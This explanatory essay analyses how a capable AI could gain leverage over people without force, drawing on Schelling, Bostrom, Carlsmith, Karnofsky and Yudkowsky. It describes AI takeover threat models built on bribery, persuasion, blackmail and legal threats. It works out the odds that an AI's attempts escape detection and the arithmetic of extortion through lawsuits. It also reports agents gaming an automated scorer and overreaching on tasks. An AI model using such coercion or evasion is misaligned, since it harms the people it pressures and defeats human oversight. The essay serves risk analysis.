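# How a capable AI could gain leverage over people without physical force

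## What does it mean for an AI to have leverage over people?

In everyday speech, leverage is whatever lets one person get another to do something without physical force. For example, a tenant has leverage over a landlord who can't find anyone else to take the flat. One worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a capable system could gain this kind of leverage over a great many people without a body or weapons.

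Leverage is the ability to change what people do by changing what they gain, lose or believe, without physically compelling them. Direct force is physical compulsion or destruction, by weapons, robots or people acting as soldiers. For example, an AI uses leverage if it offers someone a thousand dollars to stay in a room, and direct force if it remotely locks the door to trap them there.

### Force, threats and mere influence

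The economist Thomas Schelling drew a similar line in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) traces the modern study of coercion to that book. Schelling distinguishes between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Brute force has to overcome the other side's strength, while a threat works on their wants and fears, and works best when nobody has to carry it out. Brute force can achieve only what needs no cooperation from the victim. A policeman can knock a man unconscious, but to get him to walk to jail, he uses a hold that hurts only while the man resists.

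In Schelling's account, a threat works only if the victim understands what the other side wants, believes that complying will spare him, and prefers complying to suffering the penalty. A victim who expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply. The same conditions would apply to an AI that emailed demands to strangers. It would gain no leverage if nobody believed its messages, or if it threatened to do the damage regardless of what they did.

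Schelling was thinking mostly of bombs and hostages, so his distinction differs from the one between leverage and direct force. A threat to bomb a city is coercion in his sense, but it belongs with direct force here because it depends on having bombs. His logic also applies when the threatened loss is a job or a reputation. Legal threats are harder to classify, because police will use force to carry out a court order if they must. A threat to sue still counts as leverage, because the person making it relies on the state's force rather than their own.

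Whoever has leverage over people can steer them towards something it is trying to bring about. Many things change people's behaviour without giving anyone leverage. A forecast of rain leads thousands of people to carry umbrellas, but the forecaster has no stake in whether they do and would have issued the same forecast to a public that ignored it. A navigation app that suggests the fastest road also only influences drivers, but its owner has leverage over them if the owner starts sending them past shops that pay for the traffic.

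Legitimate authority is harder to separate from leverage. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players do things they would not otherwise do, but they have agreed to the arrangement, and the coach uses it to build their skills and careers. Philosophers disagree about what makes such power legitimate. A strict test requires the holder to use it for the benefit of the people under it, while a looser one requires only that they end up better off. An AI that pays people good wages to serve some purpose of its own can pass the looser test but fail the strict one, which Bales leans towards. In practice, legitimacy depends a good deal on whether people know who is steering them and can stop it.

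### Power to and power over

Bales, a philosopher who works on the risks of AI, borrows two older terms. *Power to* is the capacity to bring things about, and money, computing hardware and useful technology all add to it. *Power over* is the capacity to get other people to do what they would not otherwise have done.

The difference matters because one party can gain "power to" without anyone else losing out, while "power over" is always held over somebody. A researcher who cures a cancer may grow rich and so be able to do more, and her patients can do more as well. Bales argues that it is therefore a mistake to infer that people will lose power just because AI systems will gain it, since the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power concern "power to". The inference needs a further reason, and he offers two possible ones. Human labour is useful, so an AI that can direct it can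 achieve more. People can also switch a system off or build a rival to it, so an AI with power over them can protect whatever else it has acquired.

Leverage is power over people without direct force. Bales mentions "economic levers and social manipulation" as ways an AI might gain it. Leverage also exists before anyone uses it. An employer who could fire a worker has power over that worker even when neither of them mentions it. Schelling similarly remarked that a threat is most effective when held in reserve. An AI could therefore hold leverage for a long time without any incident that an investigator could point to.

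### Five channels

A channel is one route by which leverage reaches people. Five of them will be familiar from ordinary life.

- *Exchange.* A homeowner gets a plumber to come out on a Sunday by paying double.
- *Persuasion.* A friend talks someone out of buying a house.
- *Legal threat.* A letter from the neighbour's lawyer gets a fence moved.
- *Exposure.* A clerk who knows that the manager padded his expenses always seems to get the good shifts.
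- *Dependence.* The one bookkeeper who understands a firm's old accounting software can more or less name her salary.

Exchange works on what people stand to gain, while legal threats, exposure and dependence work mainly on what they stand to lose, so Schelling's requirements apply to those three fairly directly. Persuasion, by contrast, needs no demand or bargain, and the person persuaded may never notice it. Bales, following the political theorist Steven Lukes, counts persuasion as a real exercise of power, because an agent can get its way by shaping what other people want and believe to suit its own interests.

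An AI could also combine these channels. In an example from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI threatens to have the whole legal code enforced against anyone who disobeys it. The threat would be most effective against people whose violations the AI had already found.

Hacking can support any of the five channels, but it is not a sixth, because breaking into a computer does not by itself make anybody do anything. Stolen money can pay for help, and private messages can show what is likely to persuade someone. Internal documents can serve as evidence in a lawsuit or embarrass whoever wrote them. An intruder who takes over a hospital's records system makes the hospital dependent on the intruder.

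### Agents, misalignment and loss of control

A chatbot that only answers questions can persuade, but it has little access to the other channels. An AI agent has more access because it can use software, accounts and messages to pursue a task over many steps, often with little human supervision. How much leverage an agent could build depends partly on what people allow it to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists the permissions relevant to the risk of losing control of AI, including making financial transactions, opening online accounts and communicating with other systems. A business that wants an agent to handle its purchasing has to grant most of these permissions.

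A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. This can happen by accident. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment also varies in degree. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much. Such a system is misaligned but no cause for worry. An AI can also apply leverage without being misaligned. A debt-collection agent that sends threatening letters on its owner's orders is doing what the owner wants, and the leverage belongs to the owner.

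Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems, or can do so only by accepting extreme harm or expense. The threshold varies between writers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a low one, which is met when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts their affairs, even if no AI gains control of anything.

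Researchers distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or because competitors have already done so. Leverage could play a part in both. An AI threatening an engineer who is about to shut a system down would be an example of the active kind, while a company that cannot function without its AI has partly lost control in the passive sense.

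An AI needs more than capability to threaten people or take control. *SysAdmin* (2026), which measures power-seeking in leading AI models, treats loss of control as requiring both the capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the system needs a setting that gives it the opportunity. The five channels concern capability and opportunity. Whether AI systems have the propensity is a separate and more disputed question.

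### Why an AI might seek influence

The best-known reason to expect such a propensity is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate aims are useful for almost any final aim. An AI set to cure a disease and an AI set to run a shipping company have different goals, but both would get further with money, good information and people willing to help, and both would fail if somebody switched them off halfway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012, and concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these intermediate aims. Influence over people helps with nearly all of these aims. The argument is strongest for large, open-ended goals. A system built to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could use any amount of influence, while a system that has to advise on a single stock trade within the next minute, to take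 an example from Bales, has little use for it.

Philosophers contest this thesis. Thorstad thinks it conflates the claim that power would help an agent with the claim that the agent will pursue it. He observes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument that AI will disempower humanity needs an even stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

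Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to settle the matter mathematically. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They proved that, for most ways of distributing the rewards, moves that keep more options open tend to be better. The agent can't leave the shutdown state, so most distributions favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with a large closed network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is big enough, the same theorem implies that most distributions favour entering it. It seems much more likely that we can learn rather little about how a trained system will behave by counting its options than that a dangerous AI could be trapped for ever in such a network.

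In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks whether a rational agent with randomly chosen final goals would pursue power, and finds "an element of truth" in the claim that it would. But in many situations one cannot rank the agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing its goals, and then the claim predicts nothing. The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

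A single bribe or threatened lawsuit is far from absolute power, so this result gives little reason to expect either in any particular case. But Thorstad mainly argues against the catastrophic version. He grants that most people pursue money and other modest forms of power some of the time, and it would not be very surprising if AI agents did too. The evidence so far fits a modest reading. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. That is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that will overreach to finish a job might well seek leverage over a person who stands in its way, even if it has no interest in power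 beyond the job.

### What "sufficiently capable" means

A reasonable standard for an AI capable of gaining leverage over people starts with expert skill in law, business and conversation, all in the same system. Most schemes that rest on leverage need both legal and sales skills, and a good lawyer may be bad at selling. The system must also be able to run as many copies, so that it can hold thousands of serious conversations at once, where a persuasive person can hold only one, and share what it learns between them. Finally, it must be able to carry out long plans, because trust, money and dependence take time to build up.

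This last ability was the weak point until recently. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents could not yet operate on their own for the long periods that loss of control would require, although the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By July, about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate computing environments had coordinated for days on ways to trick an automated scorer, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). That was software work, though, whereas building up a business or winning someone's confidence can take months and involves people who change their minds.

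An AI doesn't need to be superintelligent, meaning far better than people at practically everything, to gain leverage over people. If anything, leverage matters less to a system like that. Bales points out that such an advanced AI would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human resistance, while a very weak one could not get power over people. Leverage is most useful to an AI between these extremes, which is capable enough to get people to do things but still needs them for tasks such as signing a lease.

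## Why would a capable AI not need physical force?

*Memetic Judo #2*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, lists ways an AI without a body could affect the world. It responds to a common objection from people who doubt that AI could be dangerous, which is that it has no body. Its shortest reply is that a human dictator couldn't invade another country on his own either. The skeptics also argue that a program can't break down a door and would be foolish to turn on the people who keep its servers running.

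The fuller argument has four premises:

1. Most human power works through other people's cooperation.
2. Many ways of obtaining that cooperation need only messages, money and documents.
3. An AI could have advantages in using them, such as speed, large numbers of copies, breadth of knowledge, patience and coordination.
4. The channels can replace and strengthen one another, so closing one is not enough.

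If all four hold, an AI could get a great many people to act for it without any force of its own.

### Where the argument came from

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group, lists them as improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Social manipulation and making money work largely through other people. But Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, and an AI that capable would hardly need to bargain. In an older story by Yudkowsky, the AI needs people only for some laboratory work, which it gets done by paying, blackmailing or fooling somebody. After that, it relies on advanced technology.

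Researcher Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) moved the argument away from single scenarios by describing four ways in which AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans. They are "disjunctive" because any one of them would be bad, though more than one could happen. Sotala developed the idea in a book chapter, which he summarised in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018). He also argued that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent if it had enough of one crucial capability, such as social manipulation. It might not even need to escape. A company's AI might officially only give advice, but if that advice had never been wrong, nobody would want to risk their job by going against it.

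The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in 2021) goes through eleven factors that would affect an AI's attempt to gain power. One is human labour, which an AI could obtain by payment, promises, persuasion or coercion. Another is broader social influence, for example over political debate, lobbying or regulators. Carlsmith included the list partly to show how many constraints an AI would face, and he called the step from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial".

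In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that even AIs with roughly human skills would be dangerous if there were enough of them and they worked together. *Memetic Judo #2* likewise assumes an AI with only expert human skill in most fields, fast data processing, and the ability to copy itself, so that readers who reject superintelligence can still follow the argument.

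Yudkowsky and Nate Soares then brought the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, adds that an AI might get help by "just asking". It argues that people believe AIs are stuck in a box because they fail to imagine an AI being as resourceful as they would be in its place.

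Most of these writers treat leverage as a step toward force. Bostrom's AI prepares in secret and then acts openly, perhaps by killing people at the outset. Karnofsky defines "defeat" as AIs being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he explicitly sets subtle manipulation aside. His AIs recruit human allies to get property where nobody will shut them down, and then build weapons. These works therefore give good support to the idea that an AI could start without force, but much less to the idea that it could finish without it. Sotala comes closest to supporting the second idea, with a scenario where people hand over one function after another because the AI systems are profitable and good at giving them nice things. Carlsmith also allows that an AI could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services.

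### Acting through other people

A dictator's power hardly depends on his own physical strength. He gives an order, an official passes it on, and thousands of people carry it out because they hope for a reward, fear punishment or believe in him. Yudkowsky and Soares mention crime bosses who ran their organizations from prison. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, notes that people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met in person. Many employees of large companies do this.

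These examples show that someone can exercise power from a distance, but they show less about how to acquire it from nothing. The jailed boss has associates who knew him before his arrest, and some of them will hurt people for him. The dictator has an army, so physical force backs his orders even though he never uses any himself. An AI that starts with no followers and no reputation is more like a stranger writing letters. The trusted adviser that Sotala describes is much better placed, because people in charge already listen to it.

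Power that depends on cooperation also disappears when people stop cooperating. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, points out that companies, governments and armies all fail if people leave them, and that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even if ordered to. An AI that works through people would face the same check. Fisher expects automation to remove it, since a fully automated institution has no people who could refuse orders.

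### What a message can do

Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Remote workers negotiate contracts, raise money, file complaints and hire people they will never meet. Such an AI could make an offer with a message and a means of payment, a legal threat with a document, and a threat of exposure with some information and an address to send it to.

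People may help an AI without knowing it. *Memetic Judo #2* sorts an AI's possible helpers into people who don't realise they are working for an AI, people who think it is on their side, victims of blackmail, and people who want to do harm. The unwitting group would probably be the largest, because ordinary paid work requires no loyalty and raises few questions.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a language model once caused hundreds of people to show up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, without trying to. Evidently it can be easy to get people to go somewhere when it takes only a free evening, though the same people might well refuse to sign a lease for a stranger. An AI can't replace a failed disk or sign for a parcel by email, but an email may be enough to get the cooperation of someone who will.

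### What an AI would be better at

The most striking advantage an AI might have is its numbers. Karnofsky's estimate relies on work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which training the first human-level AI takes around 10^30 computer operations and running one copy takes around 10^14 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^21 per year. Dividing the first figure by the last shows that whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computing power to run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and Karnofsky puts it at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

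Those figures describe a hypothetical system of about 2036. Amodei expects that the hardware used to train a powerful AI will be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects computing clusters of that size around 2027. With even a few million copies, every adult in a large city could have a separate one to correspond with.

Speed probably helps less than these numbers suggest. An AI can read a contract in seconds, but a landlord may still take days to reply, and people take their own time to trust somebody. Amodei acknowledges that the response time of the physical world may hold an AI back. Running many copies reduces some of the delay, because they can carry on many slow conversations at once.

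Breadth of knowledge is an easily underrated source of leverage. A programmer may find a fault in a firm's software without realising that it puts the firm in breach of a contract, while the firm's lawyer knows the contract but never looks at the software. A system that understood both would notice the breach and could use it as leverage.

How long an AI could wait before seeking power depends on its situation. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned AI with long-term aims might behave well for a long time after its release, because an open attempt to gain power is not yet worth the risk. But an AI with rivals may not be able to wait. Sotala describes AIs that act early despite poor odds because they expect that, if they wait, another system will act first and make their odds even worse. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next year has a similar reason to hurry.

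Carlsmith also thinks that copies of one system may coordinate and share information much better than groups of people do. But copies also share weaknesses. If one has a habit that gives it away, the others probably do too, and an investigator who learns to spot one can look for the rest. Carlsmith adds that an AI could outperform the best individual workers without outperforming the best human organisations, which will have advanced technology and AI systems of their own.

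### Swapping and combining channels

A comment in the reading group on Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, explains how an AI could use one ability in place of another. An AI with superhuman powers of persuasion could talk human researchers into helping it. An AI that was only as persuasive as a person could probably get the same help if it had a lot of money, which it could acquire through business or hacking.

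An AI could also combine these channels. Karnofsky describes AIs that deceive a company for long enough to recruit a few important allies and then threaten people in positions of power. In its account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, the careers charity 80,000 Hours lists seven techniques an AI might use and says they could all interact. For instance, being good at deceiving people would make the other techniques easier.

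Closing one channel achieves little if the AI can switch to another, but it can weaken all the others if they depend on it. An AI with no money, for example, can't hire anyone, rent computers or pay a court fee. The fourth premise is therefore only partly right, since closing the right channel could badly damage an AI's plans, even though closing just one may not be enough to stop them.

### Some illustrative numbers

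A little arithmetic makes the logic clearer. All the probabilities here are invented.

Suppose an AI has ten independent routes to some goal, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is about 65 per cent. Closing one route lowers that only to about 61 per cent, and closing five still leaves about 41 per cent.

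That result depends heavily on the routes being independent. Suppose instead that every route needs a bank account, and that each will work if and only if a bank opens one for the AI. Then the routes succeed or fail together, and the chance of success stays at 10 per cent whether there are ten of them or a thousand.

The truth presumably lies somewhere in between. If there is an even chance that a shared obstacle blocks all ten routes, and each route has a 20 per cent chance of working when it doesn't, each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall. The chance that at least one works is then half of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 45 per cent.

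An AI may also have to stay hidden. If each attempt carries a 30 per cent risk of detection, the chance that ten attempts all go unnoticed is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. The 65 per cent figure assumed that the AI could make every attempt whether or not anyone noticed. A fairer calculation gives each attempt a 10 per cent chance of success, a 30 per cent chance that people notice and shut the AI down, and a 60 per cent chance of failing unnoticed, which lets the AI try again. With ten such attempts, the AI succeeds before anyone stops it only about 25 per cent of the time. Its chance can't rise above 25 per cent however many attempts it makes, because each one is three times as likely to be detected as to succeed.

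An AI with many options doesn't have to try them all. Options are most valuable to an AI that can tell in advance which is best, because it then risks only one attempt. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at foreseeing which attempts people would notice and correct. That would mean fewer failed attempts, and so fewer warnings for everyone else.

Some failures also set an AI back more than others. An AI whose job offer is turned down loses almost nothing and can ask the next person, but one that tries to blackmail someone who refuses has given that person both evidence and a motive to report it. Even a step that looks harmless can be risky in the wrong setting. Carlsmith imagines a laboratory noticing that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shutting the AI down.

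### "Humans can do all this too"

*Memetic Judo #2* gives three reasons why fraudsters, lobbyists, blackmailers and billionaires have used these channels for centuries without any of them taking over the world. Very few people pursue one goal to extremes, and few would knowingly pursue a goal that causes human extinction. No individual has the AI's range of expert skills or its speed, so matching it would take a large team of specialists who never fell out with one another.

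The replies about goals don't help much. They might explain why few people have tried, though history has had many would-be conquerors. They also depend on an AI having such extreme goals, which Thorstad and others dispute. The point about skills and teamwork is much better. Karnofsky illustrates it well by imagining a rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans, comparable in size to our own, who live on another planet and are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should be worried about them, even though each of them would be merely human.

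No human has managed to take over the world. Ambitious people face rivals with the same tools, and they eventually quarrel with their allies, grow old and die. An AI might avoid some of these problems, especially if its allies were copies of itself. A takeover also doesn't need a single winner. Carlsmith points out that humans have disempowered chimpanzees even though no one person or institution rules the world. Many competing AI systems could disempower people in the same way.

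Unlike chimpanzees, however, people would understand much of what was going on and would have AI systems to help them. The objection does refute the view that having these channels is enough. An AI's leverage would depend on how large its advantages were over people who have the same channels, as well as the courts, the police and the off switch.

### "This is only storytelling"

In 2014 the researcher Katja Grace asked readers of LessWrong how an AI on an internet-connected computer might gain control of substantial physical resources. She was collecting ideas for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In her post, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, she asked especially for routes that needed only technology that normal scientists expected within 15 years. She wrote that the list would help with preparation and that concrete pictures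 of doom would probably motivate people more than abstract arguments.

Some readers thought she was asking for horror stories. One said that a proper analysis would start with a couple of pages on the available technology, the AI's hardware and energy needs, and its motives. Another offered a parody set in 1920, in which an AI does arithmetic over the telephone, outcompetes every human with a slide rule, and takes over the world by handling the accounts of all the big companies. Machine arithmetic did arrive, but everybody got it. The parody is a good objection to stories in which only the AI has some marvellous tool. It is a weaker objection to an AI gaining leverage through bribes, jobs and lawsuits, because these already exist and work.

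One defender compared the request to governments asking experts to brainstorm possible disasters. A sceptic answered that such exercises begin with a long list of stated conditions, which this request lacked. A more useful exchange began when somebody suggested that an AI could gain its resources lawfully, by running a very successful business for years. Another reader turned this vague story into two questions that people could investigate: how the business would get round anti-monopoly law, and whether an AI chief executive could do anything outside the normal role. It could negotiate a merger, but it couldn't tell its scientists to start producing nerve gas.

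Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a sharper version of this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They object that a whole part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, and that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. They run an AI company, so they have a stake, but the demand for testable claims is reasonable. However, they mainly criticize the book's account of what AIs will want, and say much less about what an AI could get people to do.

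Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that every obstacle Sable overcomes is also a chance for people to stop it. The more obstacles a scenario includes, the less likely the AI is to get past them all. If it faces five and has an 80 per cent chance at each, to use another invented figure, it gets past all five only about a third of the time.

Defenders reply that the danger doesn't depend on any one story. 80,000 Hours notes that someone in 1945 would have been right to worry about nuclear weapons, even though they would almost certainly have mispredicted how the risk would develop. That is true, but people in 1945 had already seen the bomb work, so 1933 is a closer parallel. That year, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, without a concrete idea of what the weapons would look like. Amodei also thinks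 that concern about AI needs no "specific narrow story", but he warns that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong.

*Memetic Judo #2* says readers can reject some entries on its list as long as they accept many of the others. That is true only if the entries would fail for different reasons. A list from one person and their friends may well repeat the same mistake throughout, such as assuming that it is easy to open accounts under a false name, in which case adding more entries helps very little.

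*More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that slightly different stories of AI takeover call for substantially different research and policies, which is another reason the details matter. If an AI's best route is to hire people, banks and employers need to be on guard, but if it is to threaten lawsuits, the people to ask are judges and lawyers. Nobody can safely run Sable's takeover as an experiment, but researchers can find out what a court would do with a complaint written by an AI.

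## Could an AI use the law to make people obey it?

In a one-sentence post on X, Yudkowsky (2024) offered a "scarier prospect" to anyone not worried about human extinction. He imagined an AI that has studied all of the law, which he thinks "no human can know or obey", and threatens people with police reports and lawsuits to make them follow its orders.

The post was at least partly a joke. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in his newsletter, *AI #45* (2024), under the heading "The Lighter Side", and his only comment amounted to "sure, why not". But the scenario needs no new technology beyond the AI, since police forces and courts accept documents from strangers every day.

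The threat would give an AI much leverage only if the law is too large for anyone to know in full, most people break some part of it, and they get away with it mainly because nobody has the time to pursue them.

### A law too large to know

In *Count the Code*, Canaparo, McLaughlin and colleagues (2022) found that 1,510 sections of the US Code, which contains the general and permanent federal statutes, create at least one crime, up from 1,111 in 1994. They searched for 12 phrases that legislators use when they create a crime, such as "shall be guilty of". To test the phrases, they read 100 random sections that contained one of them, and 98 created a crime. None of 100 random sections without the phrases did.

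Many sections create several crimes, and Canaparo and colleagues estimated the total at 5,199 as of 2019. This figure is less certain than the count of sections, because deciding where one crime ends and the next begins takes judgement. The researchers worked for the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, two think tanks that generally want less regulation. Still, earlier counts are in the same range. Justice Department officials who went through the Code page by page in the 1980s counted about 3,000 crimes, and the law professor John Baker counted at least 4,450 for 2007.

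Nobody has a comparable figure for regulations, the detailed rules that agencies write under those statutes. In a May 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump said that the Code of Federal Regulations runs to over 175,000 pages and that probably nobody knows how many crimes it contains, including the Justice Department staff who enforce them.

Estimates of the number of regulatory crimes differ by about a hundredfold. *Quantifying Overcriminalization in Federal Law*, House subcommittee testimony by Canaparo's co-author McLaughlin, reports 719 hits from the same search of the 2023 regulations. Assuming three to four crimes per hit, as in the statutes, McLaughlin estimated 2,157 to 2,876 regulatory crimes. Trump's order cites an estimate of hundreds of thousands. The gap probably arises because many regulations contain no criminal language. Instead, a separate statute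 makes it a crime to break any rule issued under it, so a search for phrases like "shall be guilty of" misses those rules.

McLaughlin estimates that reading the federal regulations full-time, at the speed an average adult reads a novel, would take about three years. Many copies of a language model working in parallel could read them in an afternoon. People are also subject to state laws, city ordinances, tax rules and private contracts. Yudkowsky is therefore right that no human can know the whole law, but a person might still be able to obey it.

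### Does everyone break it?

The best-known claim that people routinely commit crimes without knowing it comes from *Three Felonies a Day*, a 2009 book by the defence lawyer Harvey Silverglate. He suggests that an ordinary professional probably commits several federal crimes a day. Silverglate doesn't count anyone's felonies, and most of the book describes prosecutions that he considers abusive, many of them under broadly worded laws on fraud or obstruction of justice. These cases are good evidence that a determined prosecutor can stretch such laws to cover conduct the defendant thought was legal, but weak evidence of how often people commit crimes in daily life.

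Some scholars think the complaint is overblown. Susan Klein and Ingrid Grobey argued in a 2012 law review article, *Debunking Claims of Over-Federalization of Criminal Law*, that the number of statutes matters much less than how prosecutors use them. Most federal cases concern a few familiar subjects, such as drugs, immigration, guns and fraud. Many crimes also require proof that the defendant knew what he was doing, so a person who breaks an obscure rule by accident may not have committed a crime. And a long list of crimes can cover a narrow range of conduct. For example, one paragraph of the federal law on destroying aircraft lists eight separate crimes, and few people would commit any of them in ordinary life.

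Three felonies a day is probably a large exaggeration for most people, but the AI in Yudkowsky's example needs only one provable violation per person, and it could be a civil one. Nearly every driver has broken a speed limit, and plenty of people have put up a shed without a permit or paid a cleaner in cash without reporting it.

This exposure also varies widely from person to person. A retired person in a rented flat has few rules to break, while a restaurant owner must follow rules on wages, hygiene, fire exits, alcohol and tax, and has probably broken at least one. An AI seeking leverage would be most interested in people who control something it wants, such as company directors, officials and data centre managers. These people tend to work under many rules.

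### Why most violations go unpunished

Police, prosecutors and regulators choose which violations to pursue, partly because they have far too few staff to pursue them all. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, attributes today's partial enforcement to the limited attention and administrative capacity of humans and their organisations. Discretion also reflects common sense. For example, a police officer may ignore a car going slightly over the speed limit because a fine would seem silly.

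Machines have already removed some of these limits. Schneier and Penney's *AI and Microdirectives* (2023) gives the example of speed cameras, which read a number plate and send the car's owner a citation. The owner then has to pay or name another driver. Copyright holders use bots to scan the internet for infringing material and send takedown notices to websites and users, hundreds of millions a day by Schneier and Penney's account.

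Cameras and copyright bots deal with violations that are easy for a machine to recognise. A capable AI agent could look for violations that currently take an attentive person to notice. It could compare a restaurant's job adverts with the minimum wage, or an aerial photograph of a house with the city's building permits, then write a complaint to the responsible agency. Finding and reporting a violation might then cost almost nothing.

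Investigating a suspected violation would still take a lot of work, because somebody has to visit the restaurant, interview the cook and establish what the owner knew. Public records also reveal only some violations. To find the rest, the AI would need private documents, and a threat based on those is closer to ordinary blackmail.

Schneier and Penney mainly fear what the state would do with such tools. They cite research, some of it Penney's, in which personalised legal threats from people in authority made others less willing to speak and act freely. An AI writing on its own behalf has no such authority, and many people would think its letter was a scam, so writing through a law firm would work better.

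### Why the threat can work without a conviction

Some simple arithmetic shows when a person would give in. All the figures here are illustrative.

Suppose an AI threatens someone with legal trouble unless they do what it says. Let *c* be the target's loss from obeying, *p* the chance that the authorities act on the AI's complaint, *L* the penalty if they do, *d* the cost of defending oneself, and *q* the chance that obeying ends the threat.

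Someone who refuses can expect to lose *pL* + *d*. Someone who obeys pays *c*, and with probability 1 − *q* still suffers the same expected loss, because the AI carries out its threat anyway. Obeying is therefore cheaper when

*c* < *q*(*pL* + *d*).

Suppose obeying would cost $2,000, the authorities act on 1 per cent of complaints, the penalty is $50,000 and a defence costs $3,000. Refusing then costs an average of $3,500, made up of $500 in penalties and $3,000 for the defence. If obeying is certain to end the matter, the target obeys, because $2,000 is less than $3,500. If the chance is only even, obeying saves an average of $1,750, which is less than it costs, so the target refuses. The target breaks even when *q*, the chance that obeying ends the matter, is about 57 per cent.

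Most of that $3,500 is the cost of the defence. Even if the authorities were certain to do nothing, the target would rather pay $2,000 than spend $3,000 on a defence. The threat would work just as well on an innocent person if proving their innocence cost the same. The enormous legal code therefore matters less than Yudkowsky's post implies. It helps the AI find a claim plausible enough to cost the target money, but the claim doesn't have to succeed.

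This result depends on the AI being able to force the target to pay for a defence without anyone else acting. A lawsuit comes close to doing that, because a defendant who ignores it can lose by default, but a police report doesn't. If the target needs a lawyer only when the authorities act, the expected cost of refusing is 1 per cent of $53,000, or $530, and it makes sense to ignore the letter. Yudkowsky mentions police reports and lawsuits together, but by this reckoning lawsuits would give the AI most of its leverage.

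Real people don't decide by such calculations. A 1 per cent chance of prison may terrify someone far more than they imply, and others would refuse to obey a machine almost regardless of the consequences.

The AI would also have trouble persuading people that obeying will help. Schelling pointed out that a threat works only if the victim expects compliance to spare him, but an AI can't give up its knowledge of a violation the way a kidnapper can release a hostage. It could make a second demand a month later, and another AI could find the same violation in the same public records. For most federal crimes, that danger lasts until the five-year limitation period ends. However, an AI that threatens thousands of people has a good reason to keep its promises, because later victims won't comply if they hear that compliance didn't protect earlier ones.

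### People have already done this

Human lawyers have already used the threat of large damages to get people to settle. Between 2003 and 2008, the American record industry took legal action against about 35,000 people for sharing music online. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that somebody deliberately copies, so even people with a decent defence had good reason not to risk a trial.

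A firm named Prenda Law took the method further. It accused people of illegally downloading pornographic films and offered to settle. In 2013, federal judge Otis Wright found that the lawyers behind the firm set their demands just below the cost of a basic defence (*c* slightly smaller than *d* in the notation above). The threat of embarrassment also pushed people to settle. The scheme brought in millions of dollars before it collapsed. Its two main lawyers had uploaded some of the films themselves to catch people downloading them. Both later pleaded guilty to federal charges and went to prison.

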